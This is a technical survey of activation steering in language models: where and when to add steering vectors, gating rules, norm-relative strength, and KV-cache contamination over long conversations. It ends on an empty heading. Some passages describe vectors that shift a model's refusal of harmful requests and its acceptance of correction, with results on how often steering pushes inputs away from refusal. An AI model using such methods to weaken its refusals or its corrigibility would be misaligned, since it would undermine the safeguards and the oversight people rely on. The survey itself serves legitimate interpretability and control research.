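# When and where to apply steering vectors in language models: layers, token positions and gates

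## Steering vectors and the choice of layer, position and moment

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. The operator adds a direction, the steering vector, to the model's internal state, which makes the model more or less likely to show some behaviour, such as refusing requests, agreeing with the user or producing toxic text. A steering vector takes minutes to compute from a few hundred examples, and a single number, the strength, sets how strongly it is applied.

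A language model has dozens of layers and writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so a steering vector can be added at one layer or many, on the user's prompt or the response, and at every token or only some. The choice matters because a push strong enough to change the model's behaviour also tends to move its internal state away from the states that occurred in training. The text then becomes less fluent or the answers less accurate.

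### The state that a steering vector changes

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vectors, one per token, make up the residual stream, and $h_{l,t}$ denotes the vector at layer $l$ and token $t$. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while a feed-forward network works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at token $t$ into a probability for every possible next token.

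A language model generates a response in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt tokens together and uses the state at the last one to produce the first token of the response. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. In every layer, attention computes a key and a value from each token's state. Later tokens take in each value in proportion to how well they match its key. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the response grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

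Adding a steering vector at layer $l$ and token $t$ changes that token's state in all the layers above, and so changes the keys and values cached for those layers. Later tokens still attend to these keys and values after steering stops, so steering only the prompt still affects the response. This lingering effect can itself do harm in a long response.

For a single token, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) traces what happens above the chosen layer. Let $F$ stand for whatever a layer adds to the stream, $\alpha$ for the strength and $v$ for the steering vector. The state at the top layer $L$ is then

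$$h_L^{\text{steered}} = h_l + \alpha v + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F(h_k^{\text{steered}}).$$

Layers only add to the stream, so the steering vector reaches the top unchanged. It also changes what each later layer adds, because those layers now work from a different state, and a vector added at a low layer passes through more of them. Each layer rescales the state to a standard length before computing anything, so it responds to the state's direction and hardly to its size.

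### Building the vector

The usual recipe takes two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, records the state at a given layer for each, and subtracts one average from the other. With $N$ matched pairs,

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_l(x_i^+) - h_l(x_i^-)\right).$$

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their contrasting pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, (A) for consent or (B) for refusal. The researchers recorded the model's state at that letter. Subtracting one state from the other cancels what the two texts share. Averaged over hundreds of questions, the remainder is mostly the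 difference between an AI that accepts correction and one that does not.

A steering vector computed as the mean difference between two sets of examples also captures any unintended systematic difference between them. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) drew about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction (1 would mean the same direction), and its steering score fell by 46%. No rule for choosing layers or tokens can repair such a vector, so comparisons of where and when to steer need to hold the vector fixed.

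### One formula for where and when

A single formula covers nearly all the ways of applying a steering vector:

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + \alpha \cdot g(x, l, t) \cdot v_l$$

Here $x$ is the prompt plus any response written so far, and $g$ is the gate, normally a number between 0 (no push) and 1 (full push). The familiar methods differ in what $g$ depends on.

| Rule | Value of the gate $g(x,l,t)$ |
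|---|---|
| Constant steering | 1 at the chosen layers and tokens, 0 elsewhere, whatever the input |
| Prompt-level gate | $c(x)$: one decision per request, taken from the prompt and kept for the whole response |
| Token-level gate | $m(h_{l,t})$: a fresh decision at each token, taken from the state there |
| Depth schedule | $w_l$: a weight for each layer, fixed in advance |

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a gate that can decide from the prompt. They compare the model's state with a second vector, which stands for a category of requests such as harmful ones, and set $g$ to 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold and to 0 if it does not. For a token-level gate, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, offer a very simple rule. If $u$ is the unit vector that points towards the wanted behaviour,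 then

$$g = 1 \text{ if } \langle h_{l,t}, u\rangle \le \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

This rule steers only the tokens whose states lie least far in the wanted direction. The threshold $\tau$ controls how many tokens it steers.

A gate can also vary continuously. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) computes the strength at each token with a linear read-out of the state and sets negative values to zero, so its $g$ can take any non-negative value, including values above 1. Different kinds of gate can also be multiplied together. For example, $g = c(x)\,w_l$ combines a prompt-level gate $c(x)$ with a schedule $w_l$ that sets the relative strength at each layer when the gate is open.

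### The same push at two tokens

An example with invented numbers shows why a gate might help. Suppose the state had only two coordinates, the first for politeness and the second for the topic of the sentence, and ordinary polite text had a value of about 4 on the first. The steering vector is $v = (1, 0)$ and the strength is 4.

| | State before | State after | Topic coordinate at unit length, before | After |
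|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (rude) | (−1, 3) | (3, 3) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Token B (already polite) | (4, 3) | (8, 3) | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Token A moves from rude to nearly polite, and its state now resembles that of ordinary polite text. Token B already had the usual politeness value, and the same push doubles it. The next layer rescales the state before using it, so Token B's larger politeness coordinate reduces the topic's share to 0.35, well below the 0.60 of normal polite text (see the last two columns). A model in that state would keep producing polite text but drift off topic.

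With $\tau = 2$, the rule of Eshraghi and colleagues would steer A but not B. Another option is to solve for the strength at each token, which gives 5 for A and 0 for B. One variant in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) does something close to this, choosing each token's strength so that the rescaled state reaches a set score. Constant steering applies the same strength to both tokens. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a main weakness of adding a fixed vector: the addition does not depend on how much of the behaviour the context already brings out, so the strength alone does not determine how the model will behave.

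The example makes the gate look more reliable than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the first coordinate measures politeness exactly. In a real model, the projection onto the steering vector is a noisy measure of politeness, so the gate can steer the wrong tokens.

### What a given strength means at different layers

How strongly a vector added at strength 4 steers the model depends on the size of the state it is added to. Panickssery and colleagues note that the state's norm (its length) generally grows exponentially from layer to layer. It can also rise abruptly, as in the two-billion-parameter model in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), where it was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. A push of length 15 would be a fifth of the state's norm at layer 22 but about a twelfth at layer 24. Choosing the best layer by testing the same strength at each one therefore compares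 relatively large pushes with small ones, and Panickssery and colleagues concede that this could have skewed their own choice.

The remedy is to state the strength relative to the norm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the relative strength as

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v_l\rVert}{r_l},$$

where $r_l$ is the average norm of unsteered states at layer $l$. An $\eta$ of 0.2 means a push one fifth as long as a typical state, in any layer and any model. Xenos and colleagues go a step further and scale the push by the norm of each token's own state, trying fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

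Expressing strength relative to the norm of the state makes numbers comparable, but the effects can still differ. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its pushes this way, and the output still collapsed at layer 24, which the paper attributes to the push being about 2.5 times longer there than at layer 22. The natural size of a push may also depend on something other than the norm. In the model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers, states at layers 22 to 24 had norms of roughly 244 to 391, but the difference between emotional and neutral examples had a length of only 33 to 59. A push of one norm would have been about seven times as long as these differences. A relative strength of 1 is therefore very large, and it seems wise to compare a proposed push with the length of the raw mean difference as well as the length of the state.

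### Measuring the effect and the cost

Studies of steering often measure toxicity and refusal. To measure toxicity, researchers have the model continue a set of text openings, often from the collection RealToxicityPrompts, and score each continuation with a separate classifier. To measure refusal, they calculate the share of requests that the model declines. They need to do this separately for harmful and harmless requests because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a constant refusal vector raises both rates. The increase for harmless requests is called over-refusal.

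Fluency usually means perplexity. If a model assigns probability $p_t$ to the $t$-th token of a text given the tokens before it, the perplexity over $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The term refers to two different tests. Raj measures how well the steered model predicts ordinary text from Wikipedia. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, instead measure how well a second model predicts the text that the steered model wrote. In their results for OPT, an older open model, steering lowered the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised perplexity from 8.9 to 13.8. Repetitive text can score well on this second test because it is easy to predict, so careful studies report repetition separately.

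MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is the standard test of knowledge and reasoning. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each subject, reduced them to two options, and recorded the average probability Llama 2 13B gave the right answer. It was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they describe as no significant effect. The lower figure is a larger loss than that description suggests, because guessing scores 0.5 on two options and a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 therefore removes almost half of the model's margin over chance.

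A judged win rate covers more of what users care about. A second language model compares the steered and unsteered responses to the same instruction, presented in random order, and picks the better one, so 50% means parity. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, away from toxicity, the steered responses won 43.2% of comparisons with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 44.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Perplexity rose from 23.0 to 41.2. The instructions were everyday ones, so there was little toxicity to remove.

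None of these numbers means much at a single strength, because any method looks harmless at a low enough strength and effective at a high enough one. A fair comparison requires raising the strength step by step and plotting the change in behaviour against the loss of fluency or capability, to see which method achieves more at the same loss. Raj uses this trade-off to choose a strength, selecting the one with the largest behavioural gain among those that lower scores on MMLU and two similar tests by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This rule does not limit losses on other measures. Under the 3-point limit, perplexity still rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the rule, fell by 10.2 points. The GSM8K figure is based on only 64 questions per condition, and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop on their own, but the drop is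 large enough to make a clean MMLU score weak evidence that steering did no damage.

### What the first methods chose

Most later work builds on three methods from 2023, which all used constant steering but with different defaults. Activation Addition, from Turner and colleagues, took its vector from the difference between a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It added this vector at one layer, at the front of the user's prompt, so that it affected the response through attention. The user had to find the layer and strength by trial and error. In a sweep over the layers of GPT-2-XL with a wedding vector, the effect was present from the first layer, peaked at layer 6 and then declined.

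*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steered individual attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selected the heads where it did best, and shifted those heads at every token the model predicted. They set the strength in standard deviations of each head's activity along the truthful direction, an early form of relative strength. Since each head feeds the residual stream through a fixed matrix, the shifts within a layer add up to one vector $v_l$, and the method fits the general formula with $g = 1$ throughout the response. It raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a benchmark of common misconceptions. Stronger steering had a drawback that perplexity would not reveal, since a model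 can avoid falsehoods by declining to comment. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the score for truth by a score for informativeness.

Panickssery and colleagues applied their method, Contrastive Activation Addition, at one middle layer (13 in the 7B version of Llama 2, usually 14 or 15 in the 13B version) and at every token after the prompt. Many later studies used this setup as their baseline. Panickssery and colleagues already suspected that it was not the best one, because steering every token of the response limits how strongly one can steer before the text degrades. They suggested that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might give more effect for the same damage, but left this to future work.

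## Steering the prompt, the response or both

The simplest schedule steers a fixed set of tokens at one strength. Common choices are every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every response token, or every token in both. *Steer Like the LLM* treats the response tokens as the standard case when it defines constant steering. The choice of tokens affects how strong the steering can be before the text becomes incoherent, and how long the effect lasts after steering stops.

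### The strength at which text breaks down

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, tried all four sets with the same vectors. They used two small chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, and 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, such as C/C++ syntax. For each concept, they computed a mean difference from up to 100 pairs of examples and added it at one layer, about a third or two thirds of the way up the model. The steered model then answered everyday questions in at most 32 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of 102 answers.

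Each set of tokens needed its own range of steering strengths, so Gao and colleagues capped each range at the lowest strength that corrupted the text in most cases.

| Steered tokens | Largest strength, Gemma 2B | Largest strength, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All response tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The limit on steering strength is lower when the whole prompt is steered than when only its last token is, by a factor of 10 in Gemma and 16 in Llama. The number of steered tokens cannot fully explain this difference, because steering up to 32 response tokens has the same limit as steering only the last prompt token. With a 20-token prompt in Gemma, the strengths at the limit would add up to 100 across the whole prompt, 50 for the last token and up to 1,600 across the response.

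A likely reason is that response steering leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, so each new token can still attend to an unsteered version of the question. Steering every prompt token removes that version. The comparison also favored response steering because the answers were too short to show damage that builds up over hundreds of tokens.

In these experiments, the share of answers that express the concept rises with steering strength, peaks and then falls, while the share of corrupted answers keeps rising. Gao and colleagues explain the variation between prompts by splitting the steering vector into two parts. One points from the model's ordinary state on that prompt toward a state that would express the concept, and the other is at right angles to it. When they shrank the part at right angles, both the concept and the corruption appeared only at higher strengths. The direction toward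 the concept differs between prompts, so a strength that is safe for one prompt can corrupt the answer to another, and the limits in the table are rough averages.

### From one steered token to the rest of the conversation

The arithmetic of attention accounts for much of the difference between steering one prompt token and steering all of them. An attention head compares a query, a vector computed from the current token's state, with the key of every earlier token. Let $k_j = W_K h_j$ be the key and $z_j = W_V h_j$ the value of token $j$, and let $d$ be the length of a key. The output of the head is

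$$o = \sum_j p_j z_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of attention that token $j$ receives. Adding $\alpha v$ to every token in a set $S$ adds $\alpha W_V v$ to each of their values. If the shares stay as they were, the output moves by

$$\Delta o = \alpha\Big(\sum_{j\in S} p_j\Big) W_V v.$$

The effect on a later token is the steering strength times the share of its attention that falls on steered tokens. Suppose 60% of a response token's attention falls on the prompt, including 5% on the last prompt token. Steering the whole prompt at strength 5 moves the output by 3 units of $W_V v$. Steering only the last token would require a strength of 60 to do the same.

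Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove a version of this exchange rate. Steering one token $j$ at the strength

$$\beta^* = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} p_i}{p_j}$$

approximates steering all of $S$ at strength $\alpha$, with an error that grows with $|q\cdot W_K v|$, the effect of the steering vector on the keys. They checked the formula on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, by comparing one steered token with 128 tokens steered at strength 0.1. Of the strengths they tried, $\beta^*$ gave the closest match in attention output. By this formula, Gemma's ratio of 10 between the two prompt limits is what one would expect if the last token drew a tenth of the attention that falls on the prompt. The formula holds the other states fixed, though, and repeated steering changes them. Zhu and Zhu add that a perfect match may be undesirable, because it could reproduce the capability loss too.

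Steering also does damage by changing the keys. In a simplified head with no position information, steering a token multiplies its attention weight, before normalization, by $\exp(\alpha\, q\cdot W_K v/\sqrt d)$. This factor cancels out if every visible token is steered equally, but if only some are, attention shifts towards or away from them. Steering the current token also changes its query, which raises the weight of some earlier tokens and lowers that of others, so constant steering of the response redirects attention even when all the keys have shifted equally. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue that this redirected attention is a primary cause of the losses in reasoning and retrieval under steering. They constrain the steering to keep attention to a small set of important tokens unchanged.

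The push then travels through a conversation in these steps:

1. The operator steers a response token at layer $l$, which alters its cached keys and values in the layers above.
2. A later token attends to these entries and takes in part of $\alpha W_V v$, even if nobody steers it. Its own keys and values, one layer further up, now carry some of the push.
3. The model picks the next word from a state that has shifted in this way, and the word joins the text that all later tokens read.
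4. The user sends another message. Software that has kept the cache processes only the new tokens, which attend to the steered entries of every previous turn. If steering is still on, the new response receives a fresh push on top of what it takes in from the cache.

Closing a gate at step 4 stops further steering but leaves the cache holding the keys and values that steering has already altered. Recomputing the cache from the transcript without steering would replace them, but the transcript would still contain the words that the model wrote while steered.

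### Contamination over many turns

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) named this build-up KV-cache contamination in *Prompt-Activation Duality*. They steered Qwen2.5 7B, a chat model from Alibaba, towards various personas over conversations of ten turns or more. According to the paper's project page, *Improving Activation Steering*, coherence declined from turn to turn even where single responses looked good, with an average drift of −18.6. Responses stayed stable under a written persona instruction in the same test, so conversation length alone did not cause the decline.

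Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering takes what a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) contributes to the output of attention and adds it at the attention step, where a real instruction would act. A token-level gate controls how much each token receives. The perturbations are smaller than those from the usual steering of the residual stream, and later layers can process them further. Average coherence drift shrank to −1.9, while expression of the persona at turn 10 rose from 78.0% to 93.1%.

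The improvement is large, but the remedy changes the steering signal, where it is applied and the gating together, so it is unclear from these figures how much the gate contributes. The diagnosis is also incomplete, because steering changes the text the model writes, and odd text in earlier turns can lower coherence later even with a clean cache. Separating this effect from that of the altered cache entries would require running the same text through the model with and without those entries.

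In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add entries to the model's key-value cache. They run a short description of the desired style through the model, compute keys and values from the resulting states, and store them in a separate bank. Selected attention heads in a few layers (five of 48 in their main model, Qwen3 30B) can attend to the bank alongside the conversation. Each token draws on the bank according to how well its query matches the stored keys, and an operator can replace the bank without changing the transcript.

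When the style has to change mid-conversation, a second bank can hold the opposite style. A gate $g = \sigma(\gamma\Delta_t)$ then raises the weight of the bank for the wanted style. $\Delta_t$ measures how much better the current query matches that bank than the opposite one, $\gamma$ sets how sharply the gate responds, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues tested such changes on 204 cases, which combined 34 scenarios, three conversation lengths (5, 16 and 24 turns) and two style changes. GPT-4o mini scored how well the model matched the new style minus how well it still matched the old one, and separately rated response quality. The contrastive steering in the table is the method of Panickssery and colleagues.

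| Model and conversations | Measure | Written instruction | Contrastive steering | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, all lengths | Alignment | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.816 |
| | Quality | 8.54 | 8.44 | 7.75 |
| Qwen3 30B, 24 turns | Alignment | 0.344 | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| | Quality | 8.54 | 8.37 | 7.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all lengths | Alignment | 1.178 | 1.554 | 1.516 |
| | Quality | 7.58 | 7.34 | 7.00 |
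| Llama 3.1 8B, 24 turns | Alignment | 0.964 | 1.380 | 1.344 |
| | Quality | 7.76 | 7.43 | 7.03 |

Contrastive steering does much better here than one would expect from the contamination account. It changed the style more than a written instruction did on both models, and its quality scores were only 0.1 to 0.33 lower. Long conversations didn't hurt it much either. On Qwen3, its alignment at 24 turns was about 6% below its average over all lengths, compared with 21% for the written instruction and 20% for Memory Inception. Memory Inception had the highest alignment on Qwen3, but its alignment on Llama was lower than contrastive steering's, and its quality was the lowest on both models.

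Kang and colleagues measured coherence over successive turns under one persona, whereas Liu and colleagues rated responses after a change of style. On Qwen3, Liu and colleagues also added their steering vectors to the output of attention, close to where the gated remedy acts. Their results still show that a written instruction can leave traces of its own. The old instruction and the turns written under it remain in the transcript and interfere with the new one. In a further test on Qwen3, they placed increasingly long passages in the opposite style before the response. As the passages grew, the written instruction lost more of its effect than contrastive steering did.

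### Steering only a few prompt tokens

If the cache carries the effect forward, an operator can steer a few prompt tokens and then stop. Turner and colleagues (2023) did this at the front of the prompt. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with steering throughout. The model had to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its response while still following the instruction. They trained each vector and its strength together by gradient descent, instead of computing the vector as a mean difference, and trained separate vectors for each choice of tokens.

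Steering the whole prompt inserted the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall scores, which combine the concept's presence with fluency and relevance to the instruction. On Qwen2.5 32B, the overall score (from 0 to 2) was 0.88 for the whole prompt, 0.93 for the prompt and response together, and 1.16 for the first two and last two prompt tokens alone. Steering the first four tokens scored 0.94 and the last four 1.08. Steering four tokens at each end scored 1.13, no better than two at each end. The low score for the whole prompt is consistent with the low limit that Gao and colleagues found there.

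Bao and colleagues also measured accuracy on a condensed version of GSM8K while steering was on. The last two columns give the overall steering score on the same questions, again from 0 to 2.

| Model | Accuracy, no steering | Written instruction | All tokens steered | Four prompt tokens steered | Steering score, all tokens | Steering score, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 61.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
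| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 68.4% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 78.2% | 0.75 | 1.04 |

Steering every token almost eliminated the ability to solve school mathematics problems. The loss on a condensed MMLU was smaller but still large. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 41.1% when all tokens were steered and to 58.4% when four were. Part of the loss comes from the task itself, since having to mention a bridge in the middle of a calculation lowers accuracy under any method, and even the written instruction lowered it.

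On the two Gemma models, steering four tokens also had less effect on the response. The prompts in this test were about 1,000 tokens long, and four steered tokens probably receive little attention among so many, so part of the preserved accuracy may reflect weaker steering. The result is clearer on Qwen2.5 32B, where steering four tokens beat full steering on both accuracy and steering score. Bao and colleagues also reduced the strength of full steering to 80% and 50%, but this did not resolve its trade-off between capability and resistance to prompts that tried to suppress the concept. At full strength, the vectors that steered every token resisted such prompts best.

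Bao and colleagues warn that ordinary steering vectors cannot simply be reused on a few prompt tokens, because the best direction differs between the two uses. Zhu and Zhu, however, used ordinary mean-difference vectors to steer only one or five tokens, starting at the last prompt token. They tested four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two rules for formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. This often kept most of the behavioural effect of full steering and preserved more accuracy. Steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one but generally preserved less accuracy, and full steering still gave the most control in several settings.

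The formatting tasks are the best evidence that early steering can have a lasting effect. The model reasons through the problem first, and the format matters only at the end, long after steering has stopped. Steering worked better than a written instruction when the model had to give the answer in plain text, despite its apparent habit of putting answers in a box. The written instruction worked well when the user wanted a box, and for sentiment and politeness.

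Zhu and Zhu also show why a steered token can stand in for an instruction. Suppose that an extra prompt token would receive weight $a_p$ and contribute value $z_p$, and that the last existing token has weight $a_n$ and value $z_n$ (weights here are the exponentials before division by their sum). The head's output is the same if the existing token instead has

$$a' = a_n + a_p, \qquad z' = \frac{a_n z_n + a_p z_p}{a_n + a_p}.$$

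One push can produce both changes if some direction alters how well the key matches the query without altering the value. The result covers a single layer with the other states held fixed, and the match gets worse as the query changes. It makes lasting effects plausible but does not fully explain them. Zhu and Zhu do not establish whether the effect persists in the model's internal state or in the words the model wrote because of the first push.

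Their comparison used, for each number of steered tokens, the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. Many operators would not accept losing a fifth of a model's capability, so the ranking under a stricter limit matters as much as the one they report.

### Steering at paragraph breaks

A schedule can also apply steering at a few points spread through the response. *VERS* (Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer; Vitenko, 2026) does this with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer and often recheck work that was already right. It steers the model away from doubt and towards the next step of the solution.

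Its steering vector comes from a pair of models that turn an internal state into a written explanation and turn an explanation back into a state. Vitenko took 35 paragraph breaks in one solution where the model was about to doubt itself. At each one, the method replaced the predicted doubt in the explanation with a prediction that the solution would continue. It converted both texts back into states and averaged the differences into a vector $N$ of length 1. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the rule is

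$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\lVert h_t\rVert N \quad \text{if } t \text{ is a paragraph break in the reasoning and } t \ge 256,$$

where $t$ counts generated tokens. With $\alpha = 1$ the push is as long as the state itself, but it falls on only a few per cent of the tokens.

On the full GSM8K test, the model generated 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. On MATH-500, a harder set, it generated 31.3% fewer tokens and lost 3.05 points, and on competition problems it generated 14.1% fewer and lost 7.0 points. Instructing the model to be concise was a strong alternative on GSM8K, cutting tokens by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy.

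Vitenko's controls show that the choice of vector matters. Random vectors at the same strength and on the same schedule never shortened the output on GSM8K or MATH-500, and they usually lengthened it. A stricter control applied the vector from SEAL, an earlier method for shortening reasoning, on the VERS schedule at the same relative strength of 0.5. On 400 mathematics problems, it saved 19.5% of tokens, compared with 29.8% for $N$, and lost slightly more accuracy.

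There is less evidence on timing. Moving the start of steering from the first paragraph break to token 256, 512 or 1,024 left the savings between 44% and 52%, with no steady change in accuracy, so token 256 has no special importance. The controls compare vectors, starting points and ways of skipping breaks, but they do not compare applying $N$ at paragraph breaks with applying it at the same number of tokens elsewhere, or at every token. Since $N$ also comes from states at paragraph breaks, it may suit those tokens for reasons unrelated to timing, and its success there does not prove that they are the best place to steer.

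Vitenko also tried to make the schedule more selective. Only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks came just before a check that turned a wrong answer into a right one. A classifier on the model's state ranked a break of this kind above another break 84% of the time. Vitenko used the classifier as a gate that switched steering off for four breaks whenever it predicted a useful check. Compared with skipping the same share of breaks at random, the gate lowered the saving from 29.5% to 20.1% and did not improve accuracy. It had to fire at about 10% of breaks to catch some of the rare useful checks, so most of its firings allowed needless checks.

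VERS also includes a test that was missing from the work on cache contamination. Vitenko ran the text of 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without steering. The tokens directly after a steered break became far more or less likely, as intended. Steering could reach the other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of their probabilities changed by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. In a separate run, the effect did not fade over the course of an answer. Steering removed at least 99% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt, from the start of an answer to the 50th paragraph. Sparse steering can therefore leave the cache almost clean even at a relative strength of 1, at least within a single long answer from a small model.

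## Choosing the layer for each input

The schedules above vary which tokens are steered but keep the layer fixed. Most studies choose that layer with a sweep, in which they add the vector at one layer at a time, measure the behaviour, and keep the layer with the best average result. The chosen layer differs by model and behaviour, and a layer that works well on average can shift the behaviour in the wrong direction on some inputs.

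### Sweeps over a single layer

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the effect of strength in a simplified model that converts one state directly into next-token probabilities. If $p(z\mid c)$ is the probability of token $z$ after the text $c$, steering at strength $\alpha$ changes it to

$$p_\alpha(z\mid c)=\frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}},$$

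where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after texts that show the concept, minus its average after the contrasting texts. As the strength rises, most tokens first gain probability and then lose it, and tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier. In the end only the tokens with the highest $M$ remain. The total probability of the concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve. Near zero strength, the loss on ordinary text grows with $\alpha^2$, so every push costs something, but halving a small push cuts its cost to about a quarter.

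In a real transformer at very high strengths, the final normalization leaves only the direction of the steering vector, so the output no longer depends on the prompt and the model converts the vector directly into token probabilities. This may be why early layers do badly, since that conversion suits states from the last layers and an early-layer vector need not translate into words for the concept. In experiments on eleven models, strong steering at a middle layer mostly favoured related words, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. At early layers, the favoured words were less related to the concept, and the share of responses expressing it changed more erratically with strength.

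Steering close to the output can instead have too little effect. *Look Before You Steer* used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the state into many separate features, and looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, 12% of the features never produced that increase at layer 20 of 26, and 27% never did at layer 22. In the 9B version, the share was 3% at layer 20 of 42 and 46% at layer 36. Each layer had its own set of features, so these figures do not track one direction across layers, but they fit the idea that a vector added late has few layers left in which to change behaviour.

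Between these extremes, the best layer depends on the task and the model. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tried three layers for each combination of four behaviours and three models. They split each contrastive vector by how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each direction, and steered with the part along the least sensitive directions. The table gives the best of the three layers and, in brackets, the share of inputs that steering still pushed the wrong way, averaged over ten steering strengths.

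| Behaviour | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Correcting the user's misconceptions | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Respectful replies to provocation | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

The refusal row is the clearest evidence of a difference between models. Qwen and Llama had the same candidates (layers 10, 16 and 20), and their best layers were at opposite ends of that range. Other comparisons are weaker. For misconceptions, for example, the candidates in Mistral were layers 19, 20 and 21, so no early layer could have been the best. Even the best layer can steer badly, as layer 20 in Qwen pushed 71% of inputs away from refusal. Azizi and colleagues also steered with only part of the contrastive vector, and the full vector may have different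 best layers.

### Finding a fixed layer without test runs

A full sweep requires steered runs at every layer. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo et al., 2026) instead chooses the layer using the examples already used to build the steering vector. In the paper's own sweep with a conscientiousness vector in Llama 3 8B, steering at early layers changed almost nothing, steering at layer 15 helped, and steering at some other layers made the model worse than no steering.

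Nguyen and colleagues' method puts all coordinates on the same scale, then takes the difference between the two states in each contrasting pair. It treats these differences as points, measures the total length of the shortest tree of straight lines connecting them, and picks the layer with the longest tree. This favours layers where the differences vary widely between examples, while an earlier rule, LayerNavigator, favours layers where the two sets of examples are well separated and the differences point the same way. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more variation between examples lengthens the tree and reduces separation, so scores for tree length and separation can rank layers in opposite orders.

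The tests of both rules used yes-or-no questions about six personality traits and beliefs. Each figure is the average probability of the answer that fits the trait or belief, with steering at one layer.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
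| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% |

TopoSteer has a clear lead only on Llama 8B. A variant that scales every difference to the same length reached 71.8% on Qwen2.5 3B, but it did no better than the main version on the other models, and an operator would not know in advance which version to use. On the two larger Qwen models, even choosing a layer at random came within half a point of the best rule.

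### Steerability

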